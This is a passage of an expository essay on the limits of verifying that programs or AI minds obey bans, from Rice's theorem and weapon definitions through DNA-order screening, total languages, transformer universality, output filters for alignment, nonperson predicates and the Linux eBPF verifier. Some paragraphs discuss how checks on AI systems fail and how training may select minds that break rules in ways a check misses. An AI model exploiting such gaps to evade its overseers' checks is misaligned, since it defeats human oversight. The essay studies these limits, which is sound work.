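Some design passes IsWeapon, so this program eventually finds it and outputs 0. A program that outputs 0 immediately has the same output but never looks for a weapon. The ban on designing weapons in thought therefore concerns an internal property, as a ban on suffering would, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

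It is also unclear what "forming" a design means. A program that lists every possible text will eventually write out every weapon design. A search for a medicine might write them out too, and reject most of them. Few people would call either one designing a weapon. It is less clear whether the medicine search has designed a weapon if it settles on a design that is also a weapon, without ever having checked for that.

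Suppose the authority says that a mind forms a design exactly when the design's plain text appears in its memory. Compliance still can't be confirmed in general. We can rewrite any program M to keep an asterisk between every two characters in its memory, so that no banned text ever appears there. A wrapper then runs the rewritten M on w and afterwards removes the asterisks from a weapon design stored the same way. The wrapper breaks the ban exactly when M halts on w.

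The trick used in this proof also shows that the definition is bad. A mind could put asterisks between the letters of a complete weapon design and still comply. The authority could count coded designs too, but any text can stand for any design under a suitable code, so the authority would have to say which codes count.

The ability ban covers every possible request. If an inspector can recognise a design when the mind forms one, dovetailing over all requests will eventually expose any violation. A program is able to form a design only if it forms one on some input, so a mind that knows how to build a weapon but would refuse every request complies. Somebody might remove the refusal, but the authority couldn't ban every program that could be edited into a weapon designer, because enough editing can turn any program into any other.

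Taken literally, the ability ban also outlaws ordinary computers, because any machine that runs the programs people give it can run the search with IsWeapon as its test. The ban outlaws any mind that follows arbitrary instructions for the same reason. To narrow the ban, the authority would have to limit how much help a request may contain.

### What counts as a weapon

All of this assumed that IsWeapon exists. Rice's theorem similarly assumes a fixed set of programs, with every program either in the set or outside it. The theorem doesn't help anyone work out which set the word "weapon" refers to.

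Whether a design is a weapon of mass destruction depends on what the object would do in the world. A design could stop being one when an effective defence becomes available, even though the program that produced it has not changed. The authority could fix the relevant facts as of a certain date, which would make "is a weapon" a property of the design alone. But its checker would need those facts, which someone would have to discover by experiment or simulation. If the weapon is itself software, the checker would have to determine what a program does, and Rice's theorem may rule out an exact test.

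Separately, a checker that examines only a program cannot always determine its user's purpose. A laboratory developing a vaccine and a group planning an attack might run the same search on the same inputs. Their programs would have the same text, outputs and internal steps, so the checker must give both the same verdict.

Governments face these problems when they write rules for biology. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new policy focuses on potential consequences.

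The new definition can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but people have to apply it case by case. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under it. If the work might, an independent board reviews it before an agency can fund it. Research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with more than trivial likelihood. The policy also calls for weighing the medical benefits of research against its possible harms, and a program could not make either judgment by looking up a property of the proposal.

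The policy also contains nothing like the thought ban. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research designs new biological agents, unless certain foreign countries, institutions or people are involved. It applies once someone proposes to create or modify an agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban funding for AI-based biology and that an interagency group will monitor such work instead.

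### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an answer is: the result of a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certainty has none. *Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty goes away once we know something else. Let H(O) be the entropy of the true answers to the question "is this harmful?", and let I(O; I) be the mutual information between those answers and a specification I. Young's theorem is that

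I(O; I) < H(O).

Young argues that some uncertainty about what is harmful always remains, however good the specification is, because the true answers come from outside the specification and so must contain information it lacks.

This doesn't follow. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is at most H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification determines the answer. A specification can contain something that originated outside it. For example, a chess program can contain all the rules of chess, even though they exist independently of any program.

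Young has a better argument about ambiguity. People mean different things by "harm", including physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage, and they weigh these differently. Doctors who can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries may disagree about which choice does less harm, even if they agree on what would happen to each patient. Young measures this ambiguity with "semantic entropy", which is zero when everyone gives a word the same meaning and rises as people give it more meanings. He conjectures that no formal system can guarantee it avoids harm while the semantic entropy of "harm" is above zero.

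A ban on weapons of mass destruction doesn't need a complete account of harm, though. An authority could draw up a narrow list of objects and ban designs for them. People who disagree about triage can still agree on whether a design matches an item on the list. This reply is compatible with Young's suggestion that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

The difficulty is defining "matches." If the list contains exact texts, the output ban is the same as the ban on a forbidden string, which is precise but misses any design that differs by a character. A list that covers everything that works like a listed object catches far more, but the checker must then work out from a text what the object would do.

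### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order already face this task. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company turns it into a physical molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls this step a natural place for a safeguard between design and production. Before filling an order, many companies use software to compare the sequence with known "sequences of concern" (DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and flag close matches for review.

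The software is meant to catch dangerous functions, but it has largely measured how similar sequences are as text. Sequences that look quite different may do the same thing, as programs can. Rice's theorem does not explain this in biology, because orders have a limited length and what a molecule does depends on chemistry and biology, which people can study in a laboratory.

Screening works well on known sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a set of test sequences and sent it to the developers of several screening tools without the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. Where a tool disagreed with the others, it was often because its developers defined a sequence of concern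 differently.

NIST has also run monthly tests for DNA suppliers since August 2025. Each test has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 count as dangerous, 200 as safe and 600 are ungraded. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the median sensitivity in July 2026 was 96.75%, so a typical supplier missed six or seven of the 200 dangerous sequences. These scores measure only how well suppliers apply an agreed standard, which may not cover everything dangerous.

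To reach that agreement for *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, four tool developers screened sequences from three groups of controlled organisms and had to settle their conflicts by discussion. They also found it unclear how regulations applied to some sequences. EBRC (2025), a US consortium for engineering biology, recommended expanding the definition of a sequence of concern beyond lists of regulated organisms to reflect how hazardous each sequence is.

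AI can redesign proteins, which makes the gap between text and function more important. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated tools on AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other approaches to screening.

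A redesigned protein may also fail to work, even if its predicted structure is similar to the original's. In a study with Microsoft and Twist Biosciences, NIST found this by making AI-designed versions of harmless proteins and measuring what they did. A tool that flagged all such designs would therefore raise some false alarms. The researchers had to test the designs in the laboratory to learn which ones worked.

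*CRC-Screen* (2026) tries to judge function more directly. It uses a language model to read a protein's public description and score how strongly the documented function calls for review by a human expert. But such a description is written only after someone has found out what the protein does or made an informed guess, so a new design doesn't have one.

Knowing exactly what a DNA sequence does would not show what a customer wants it for, since different customers can order the same sequence for different purposes. NIST orders DNA containing fragments of viral genomes to make reference materials, which help laboratories develop tests for infectious diseases. It placed twelve such orders with DNA suppliers, and in nine cases the supplier followed up with NIST before providing the DNA. In the other cases, one reason for not following up was that a supplier recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

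This is why the US health department, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks suppliers to verify the legitimacy of anyone receiving a sequence of concern. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House made customer checks a condition for selling synthetic DNA to federally funded researchers in November 2026. Under that policy, NIST maintains the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern. The rules will take full effect in October 2027 but don't cover privately funded buyers.

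### Definition comes before undecidability

An oracle that could determine whether any program halts would do little to help an authority define weapon design. With it, the authority could determine whether any program would ever output a design on a fixed list. But the authority still couldn't tell whether an unlisted design would work as a weapon, or whether the person running a search wanted a vaccine or an attack.

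If the authority had an exact definition but no oracle, it could still enforce the output ban by requiring proof that each program complies, though it would sometimes refuse harmless programs. Without a definition, it couldn't be sure that a program had broken the ban, even after confirming what the program outputs.

The first obstacle for the weapon rule is therefore defining its terms. The authority must define "weapon", and for the thought ban it must also define "forming a design". A narrow list of exact designs settles what the output ban forbids, but it misses every weapon that isn't on it. Undecidability becomes the main obstacle to checking a program before it runs only once the authority has settled the definitions.

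## Restricted architectures

Once an authority has settled what its rule forbids, it could accept only minds with a restricted design. The proof of Rice's theorem relies on a wrapper that can run any program M for as long as M takes. If no permitted design can do that, the proof does not apply to them, and a perfect check may exist. The restriction determines how much becomes decidable and what the mind can no longer do.

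### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states. Its state includes everything that affects what it does next, such as the contents of its memory. Suppose a machine has eight states and takes no input. Within eight steps, it must either stop or return to a state it has already been in. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever, so we know it never halts.

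If the machine takes inputs as it runs, we can list the states it could reach. We start with its first state, add every state that the next input could lead to, and repeat this for each new state until we find no more. The list covers every sequence of inputs, even though there are infinitely many. The machine complies with a ban on an operation exactly when it doesn't perform that operation in any state on the list.

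The same method works for internal properties. If we had a test that recognised a weapon design in a machine's memory, we could apply it to every state on the list and decide whether the machine complies with the thought ban. The suffering rule would need a similar test, which might have to look at sequences of states. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states.

Restricting programs to finite-state machines need not exclude human-like minds. A brain emulation is a finite-state machine if it simulates a fixed number of neurons and connections and stores a fixed number of digits for each.

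However, the method checks only one machine with a fixed amount of memory. Suppose a company sells a program for computers with any amount of memory. The program uses all available memory to run M on w, and performs a forbidden operation if M halts before the memory runs out. We can check the program on any one computer, but it is safe on all of them only if M never halts on w. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reaches a similar conclusion from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can always determine whether a logical statement is true in every finite structure.

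### Languages in which every program halts

An authority could instead let memory grow but require every program to halt. A language can guarantee halting by allowing only bounded loops, such as "repeat n times", where the program fixes n before the loop starts. Programs in such a language compute exactly the primitive recursive functions.

Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a more convenient language of this kind. The approach is now better known by the title of a later paper, Turner's *Total Functional Programming*. A compiler can enforce its three rules by looking only at a program's text:

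- Every basic operation must give a result, so 0 divided by 0 is 0.
- A function may call itself only on a part of the input it received. For example, a function that adds up a list may call itself on the rest of the list.
- Programs may not define certain data types that would let endless loops back in.

Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit this style. Others need rewriting. The sorting method quicksort, for example, does not fit, but every version of it has a counterpart that does and that makes exactly the same comparisons.

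A digital mind written in such a language could converse forever if it were built the way Turner describes an operating system, as a function that turns an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses. His rules for streams guarantee that each next item takes only a finite time to compute.

Several questions become easier. We can decide what a program outputs on any single input by running it. "Outputs the forbidden string on input 5" is therefore decidable, although it is extensional and non-trivial. Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions. Pérez-Acle's response rule, which requires a program always to answer eventually, now holds automatically, as long as the program can't keep sending "no answer yet". We can also confirm leaks by running a program with each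 value of the secret and comparing what it publishes.

Some questions about such programs are still undecidable, as "gradual" from the forbidden-string example shows. That program runs M on w for n steps, then outputs the forbidden string if M has halted and "nothing to report" if it hasn't. It needs only one bounded loop, so we can write it in these languages, but the authority still can't confirm that it complies with the output ban. In Matos's numerical version of the problem, no procedure can always tell whether a primitive recursive function ever outputs 0. The question of whether the function's outputs include every whole number is harder still, on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

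Simplifying such programs is also undecidable. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, showed that no algorithm can always find a way to remove instructions or nested loops without slowing a program down. For example, we could replace "gradual" with a single line that outputs "nothing to report", but only if M never halts.

Reading a program's text can still reveal properties that watching its outputs can't, and Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, works out exactly which ones. Suppose the programs of an always-halting language are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The complexity of a sequence of outputs is the number of the first program whose outputs begin with that sequence, which we can compute because every program halts. Given a computable function h that grows without limit, consider the property that, for every n, the program's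 first n outputs have complexity at most h(n).

No finite number of outputs could confirm this. But if we know that program 500 produced the outputs, their complexity cannot exceed 500, so we need to check only the values of n for which h(n) is below 500. Hoyrup proves that we can build every confirmable property from complexity limits of this kind and conditions on finitely many outputs. The property "never outputs the forbidden string" is not confirmable.

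### Neural networks of fixed size

A feedforward neural network passes numbers once through a fixed series of layers and outputs the result. It always halts, and its input has a fixed size of L bits, so we can decide any extensional property by trying all 2^L inputs. We can also decide an internal property this way if we have a test for it that applies to the numbers inside the network. "Gradual" caused trouble because its input could be arbitrarily large, which can't happen here. But trying every input can take an enormous amount of computation. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels.

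Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so a checker can examine each linear piece instead of each input. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that verifying these networks is NP-complete works because ReLU units can imitate logic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and consider:

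1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

This is 1 if at least one of x, y and z is true, and 0 if none is. By combining such expressions, we can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. Extra units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Checking whether the network ever outputs 1 then means checking whether the formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows a method for this that is always fast.

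Violations are still easier to prove than compliance, because anyone who finds an input that breaks the rule can prove it by running the network once, while compliance may have no short proof. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives Reluplex and Marabou as examples of sound and complete solvers that take exponential time in the worst case. Trained networks may often be easier to verify than the worst case, but an applicant with something to hide could build a network around a hard formula. Faster verifiers exist, but they reject some safe networks.

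### Building from verified parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI systems so that their safety follows from their architecture. They assume a judge, a program that takes a system's input and output and approves or rejects the output. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

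One proposal is to start from a finite set of models and operations that people have proved to be aligned and to preserve alignment when combined. Developers could then build infinitely many aligned systems from these parts. Neural networks can be guaranteed to halt in the same way, because each layer takes a fixed amount of computation and any finite stack of layers therefore does too.

For alignment itself, Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the model's outputs. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system sends a stock answer that the judge is known to approve. This works for any model that always halts, and nobody has to inspect the model first. For example, it would make "gradual" safe whether or not M halts.

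Melo and colleagues insist that a model must halt, because a filter can't act on a model that never produces an output. They point out that a language model that always halts when run alone may run forever once a developer puts it in a loop to make an agent. They would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They also suggest limiting the final states to a number small enough, perhaps 32, that human specialists can examine each one.

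The counter guarantees that the system halts. The other suggestion, a utility function with a growing penalty for continuing to run, gives the system a reason to stop, but someone would still have to prove that the system would stop.

Melo and colleagues also claim that ensuring halting is decidable makes other non-trivial properties decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, as in their neural network example, but not in general, and "gradual" is a counterexample. They acknowledge that a system may be misaligned even where alignment is decidable, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For the weapon rule, the judge would need something like IsWeapon.

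The filter also checks only outputs, so a mind could design a weapon in thought, or suffer, before the filter had anything to examine. Enforcing the thought ban or the suffering rule by construction would require parts that comply and a way of combining them that preserves compliance. The second condition is demanding, because two compliant components could each write half of a weapon design. Similarly, if an emulated brain can suffer, its simulated neurons presumably can't suffer individually, so using only parts that don't suffer would not guarantee that the whole doesn't.

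### The missing interpreter

An always-halting language has to leave out some programs that always halt, such as its own interpreter. This would be a program, run(p, x), that takes the text of any program p in the language and an input x, and outputs whatever p outputs for x. Suppose that we could write "run" in the language itself. We could then write:

```
diagonal(p):
    output run(p, p) + 1
```

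Let d be the text of "diagonal". Since "diagonal" is in the language, it halts on every input, including d, for which it outputs run(d, d) + 1. But run(d, d) is by definition the output of "diagonal" on d, so this output would be 1 greater than itself. The language therefore can't contain "run". A universal language avoids the contradiction because "diagonal" runs forever when given its own text.

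According to *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024), the same proof works for any class of always-halting programs that can express steps such as adding 1. An interpreter that Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg wrote in 2016 seems to be an exception. It interprets the always-halting language F-omega and is itself written in F-omega. It takes programs in a form that includes type information, and the language's type rules can block a construction like "diagonal", which runs a program on its own representation.

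In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter was loose enough to allow one in almost any language whose programs always halt, and he asked for a better definition. Ding and Zhang then proved that a self-interpreter is still impossible in such a language if the interpreter receives programs as plain data and checks their types itself, and the language can combine the code of a program with that of its input. Practical interpreters usually receive programs as text, and so would a mind that reads code from other people.

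### Minds that write and run code

An always-halting language cannot express its own interpreter, which might seem to rule out writing any capable mind in it. Learning a procedure can mean storing instructions and following them later, as an interpreter does.

Turner thought programmers could manage without the interpreter, for two reasons. First, a stronger always-halting language can contain the interpreter for a weaker one, and a still stronger language can contain the interpreter for that one. Second, a language can contain its own compiler, because translating a program doesn't require running it. A mind could write a program in its own language, compile it and have the computer run it. Together, the mind and the computer would form a system that the mind's language can't express. This system would still halt on each task if the computer accepted only programs in that language and the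 mind could start only a limited number of them.

A simpler solution is a step limit. The program run(p, x, n) carries out up to n steps of p on x, and reports a timeout if p hasn't finished. It needs only a bounded loop, so an always-halting language can express it, even if p is written in a universal language. The diagonal proof no longer works, because "diagonal" can't finish running a copy of itself within the limit and gets a timeout instead. The workshop paper *fuelled self reducer* (2025) explores a version of this idea for System T, a small always-halting language, with "fuel" as the limit. Turner also notes that any algorithm with a known bound on its running time can be written in his language if the programmer adds a counter.

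The limit can be far more steps than any real computer could perform, so it barely restricts a mind in practice. The mind can learn procedures, write and run code, and use an external memory that grows from one turn to the next, while finishing every turn.

But a mind that can run stored code for n steps can also store M and act like "gradual", breaking a ban only if M halts. If every program in a language halts and the language is rich enough to express such minds, they will always respond, but their compliance with bans still isn't decidable.

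### When a transformer becomes universal

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that read a stretch of text and predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Each prediction takes a limited amount of computation, but the model then adds the token to the text and predicts again, and it may write a long scratchpad, or "chain of thought", before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether this repetition makes transformers universal, partly because they define "transformer" differently.

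Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that most proofs of universality allow the model to change with the task. As the input or the computation gets longer, the proofs give the model more precise numbers or a longer context window (the amount of text it can process at once). They therefore describe a series of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window and fixed precision.

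For example, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the number of parameters and the precision constant, but the context window must be long enough to match the memory the computation uses. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) needs precision that still grows, though only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the time or memory used.

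Cui and colleagues show that, for a fixed model, the power of the whole system depends on how it handles text that doesn't fit in the context window. The table gives their results and what these imply for a ban on some visible act.

| How the system handles long text | Power of the system | Can we decide whether it breaks the ban on one given input? | Can we decide whether it breaks the ban on any input? |
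|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces older text with a summary | At most a finite-state machine | Yes | Yes |
| It moves the window along the text, dropping a token from the front for each one it adds at the end | Memory proportional to the length of the input | Yes | No |
| It reads and writes an unlimited external memory | Universal | No | No |

A system that summarises can't check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical, because it has to compress the first text into a summary of limited size. A system with a moving window can do much more. Cui and colleagues show that a window of only two tokens is enough to simulate any program whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. We can check whether such a system breaks the ban on one given input, because the text never gets longer and we can run the system until it halts or a text repeats. But we can't check this for all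 inputs at once. Suppose the system uses an input of n tokens as memory to run a program M on a fixed input w, and breaks the ban if M halts within that space. Then it breaks the ban on some input exactly when M halts on w, so a method for checking all inputs would solve the halting problem.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single finite-precision transformer of a standard type can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a scratchpad. Rounding eventually makes the codes that mark positions in the text repeat, and it can reduce very small attention weights to zero.

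They then put finite-precision transformers in a loop with an external memory and a few simple tools. One transformer determines whether to continue and another carries out the next step, although a single transformer can do both. Each pass through the loop performs one step of a Turing machine and saves the result. For any Turing machine, including a universal one, some agent of this kind computes the same thing.

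Qiao and colleagues also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. On the longest expressions, running a model in such a loop raised its accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short ones, the loop sometimes did not help or reduced accuracy, because an error at any step spoils the answer. The gains on long expressions give developers a practical reason to add the loop and memory that can make a system universal, though no experiment of this size could show that a system is universal.

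Agarwal notes that deployed language models with fixed windows and fixed precision are not strictly universal, so the relevant limit for them is the NP-hardness of verifying networks, not Rice's theorem. This is reasonable for a model that answers by itself, but Cui and colleagues note that a system that can run Python programs is universal whatever transformer it contains, if we ignore the limits of real hardware. An authority that relies on a restricted architecture therefore has to inspect and control a mind's memory and tools as well as its network. Otherwise, someone could make a finite-state system universal by adding a Python tool after the inspection.

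## Checks that may answer "don't know"

An authority that can't control a mind's architecture, memory and tools can still accept programs in any language if its check may answer "don't know". The check answers "cleared" only when it has established that the program keeps the rule, and "don't know" otherwise.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a sound check that may answer "don't know". Such a check answers "don't know" when given a contrary program. The program then behaves harmlessly, so the check has failed to clear a harmless program, but its answer was not false.

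Soundness alone is worth little, though. The check also has to clear enough of the programs that people want to run.

### Following ranges instead of values

The standard way to build such checks is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The check runs the program once on a rough description of all its inputs, instead of on each input in turn. The description could give the sign of each variable or the range its value must lie in.

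Here is a program whose input n is a whole number from 0 to 10:

```
double(n):
    x = n + 5
    y = 2 * x
    if y > 40, perform the forbidden operation
```

Since n is between 0 and 10, x is between 5 and 15, and y is between 10 and 30. So y is never above 40, and the check can clear the program without trying any of the eleven inputs, with the same amount of work as if there were a billion.

The next program is also safe, but the same check fails to clear it:

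```
split(n):
    x = n
    y = 10 - n
    if x + y > 10, perform the forbidden operation
```

Here x is between 0 and 10, and so is y. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 20, which includes numbers above 10, so the check answers "don't know". But x + y is always 10. The check misses this because it stores a separate range for each variable and doesn't record that both values came from the same n.

The method is sound as long as every range contains all the values that the variable can have. A range may also contain values that never occur. In "double", for example, the range for y includes 11, although y is always even. Extra values can cause the check to answer "don't know" about a safe program, but they can't cause it to clear an unsafe one.

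Ranges can also deal with loops. Countdown reads n, subtracts 1 while n is greater than 0, and outputs n. Before the loop, n is 0 or more. Inside the loop, n is at least 1, so after the subtraction it is again 0 or more. Another pass would give the same range, so the check can stop. The loop ends only when n is not greater than 0, so n must then be 0. Countdown can therefore output only 0, however large its input.

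A loop that counts upwards is harder to check. The range of possible values is 0 to 1 after one pass, 0 to 2 after the next, and so on without end. To be sure of finishing, the check widens the range to "0 or more" after a few passes, but this discards information that might have shown the program to be safe.

The check clears more programs when it uses a more detailed description. If it also recorded the sums of pairs of variables, it would clear "split". This takes more time and memory, and the check would still answer "don't know" for some safe programs.

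### Nonperson predicates

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a check of this kind for minds. He points out that astronomers made their best predictions by simulating a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. If predicting people works the same way, an AI testing its hypotheses could create and discard trillions of models that are people.

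He therefore wants a test that the AI applies to each model before running it. The test must output 1 for every person and may output either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model is not a person. In a later wiki entry, *Nonperson predicate* (2015), he calls 0 "Definitely not a person" and 1 "Don't know".

An AI could use several such predicates. If each is sound, a model needs to be cleared by only one of them. Yudkowsky hopes that quick predicates would clear the vast majority of models, and that more specialised predicates would handle models of actual people. The suffering rule would need stricter predicates than his, because something can suffer without being a person, as many animals do.

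A useful predicate must also pass enough computations that a capable AI can be built from them. Yudkowsky points out that without this condition, "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person" would be an adequate predicate. The condition is hard to meet because a capable AI needs some models of people, and those are the computations most likely to be people themselves.

The LessWrong user bogdan butnaru adds that the predicate must not commit mind crime while it evaluates a program. This rules out any predicate that runs the model to see what happens, but still allows methods like range analysis, which never run the program on a real input. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests that an AI could also reason abstractly about a model it is not allowed to run, although that reasoning would have to pass the predicate too.

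Yudkowsky also worries that an AI searching for accurate models of people will tend to find the flaws in any predicate. Suppose a predicate wrongly clears one model in a billion. If the AI chose among cleared models at random, it would almost never pick that one. But the AI looks for the model that predicts people best, and a model that is actually a person might predict people very well. The AI could therefore pick the wrongly cleared model without any wish to evade the predicate.

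A sound predicate has no such flaws, but it is hard to know whether a predicate is sound. We can prove that range analysis is sound because arithmetic determines which values a variable can have. To prove the same of a predicate for suffering, we would need to know at least some conditions under which a computation does not suffer. Yudkowsky says that understanding when consciousness is absent would be enough in theory, but he suspects that in practice nobody can understand this without also understanding when consciousness is present. In 2008 he could offer only trivial predicates.

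### Admission lists and the programs they omit

A gatekeeper may not need to clear every harmless program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs it must admit from those it merely may admit, and asks when it can meet its obligations without admitting anything forbidden. It needs an admission list A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where O contains the programs it must admit and P contains all the permitted ones. In words, everything in O is on the list, and everything on the list is permitted. He proves that a gatekeeper that must always answer can do this exactly when some decidable list satisfies the condition. If it may keep applicants waiting indefinitely, a confirmable list is enough.

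For example, suppose the gatekeeper has to admit only programs with two instructions, which load a number and return it. It can recognise these programs by reading them, and they all follow the safety, confidentiality and response rules. So the gatekeeper can meet its obligations, even though compliance with each rule is undecidable in general.

If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, O and P are the same, and no confirmable list exists. Making some programs optional does not always help. Suppose every program comes in two versions, one labelled "must admit if safe" and the other "may admit if safe". Half of the safe programs are now optional, but a list that covered all the obligatory ones would still let us confirm the safety of every safe program. The gatekeeper needs a set it can check that contains every obligatory program and no forbidden ones.

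Any sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, we could add them by name and cover every safe program, which is impossible. One omitted program searches for a certificate of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. This program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, one of which cleared any program whose text did not contain the forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker cleared its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

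Random guessing does not help here either. Suppose a gatekeeper flips coins, never admits a forbidden program, and has some chance of admitting each obligatory one. A gatekeeper without coins can do as well by trying every possible sequence of flips and admitting a program if any of them leads to admission.

### Measurements on random programs

None of this shows how often a check fails on programs that nobody designed to defeat it. Pérez-Acle's tests on 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, give some idea. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe.

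He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the operation by then. Unlike the checks above, this test never answers "don't know", and it is unsound because it can pass a program that performs the operation later. The table shows its errors, excluding programs for which he could not establish whether they ever perform the operation.

| Length of the test | Unsafe programs it wrongly passed |
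|---|---|
| 8 steps | None of the 4-instruction programs, rising to 30.2% of the 24-instruction ones |
| 16 steps | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 steps | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

Unsafe programs typically broke the rule within six steps. But longer programs could take longer to break it, so no test length is enough for all programs. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, which looked for a square number of at least one million, failed at step 1,001.

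However long the confidentiality test ran beyond 64 steps, it wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. In the longest tests, every wrongly refused program published the same endless series of values for both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other, so the two series looked different.

Pérez-Acle tested sound checks, which give a verdict only on conclusive evidence, on all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions. None of their verdicts was wrong. They settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases. For confidentiality, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish.

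He also measured how many permitted machines a very crude admission list would refuse. He used finite-state machines, for which an exact check is possible, so none of the refusals were due to undecidability. The list admitted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It admitted 71.9% of the permitted machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The permitted machines it refused contain the operation in a state they can never reach, and larger machines can have more such states. An equivalent list for confidentiality admitted only machines that publish nothing, and the share it admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

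These results suggest that hard cases are rare among short random programs, but they are weak evidence about minds. A random sequence of 24 instructions usually does something simple straight away, while a mind may act on something it learned years earlier, so a long delay before a violation would not be unusual. Minds are also selected by training rather than sampled at random. If developers keep only the minds that pass a check, they may be selecting for minds that break the rule in ways the check misses.

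In another simulation, Pérez-Acle tested each of eight gatekeepers on its own contrary programs, with eight different time limits. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the whole time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that flipped a coin, were always wrong.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

Millions of computers already rely on a check that rejects any program it can't confirm is safe. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lets users add small programs through a system called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. An error in one of these programs could crash the whole machine, so the kernel runs a verifier on each one before loading it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the verifier's requirements, including that a program use only memory it has permission to use, release any resources it acquires,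 and terminate.

The verifier applies abstract interpretation separately to each path through the code. For each variable, it keeps four ranges and a record of which binary digits it knows, as Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*. It can use each of these descriptions to refine the others. If a range is 2 to 6 but the known digits allow only 4 and 6, the range becomes 4 to 6. It also uses the program's conditions to narrow ranges. If a value is between 5 and 15 and the program takes the branch for values above 10, the verifier uses the range 11 to 15 on that branch.

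The verifier still makes the same mistake that our check made with "split". *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts where the first ends and takes at most 800 − u bytes, so it can't go past the end. But the verifier gives both u and 800 − u the range 0 to 800, adds them to get 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program.

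The verifier also rejects programs that are too large to analyse. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the limits as 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and a million for privileged ones.

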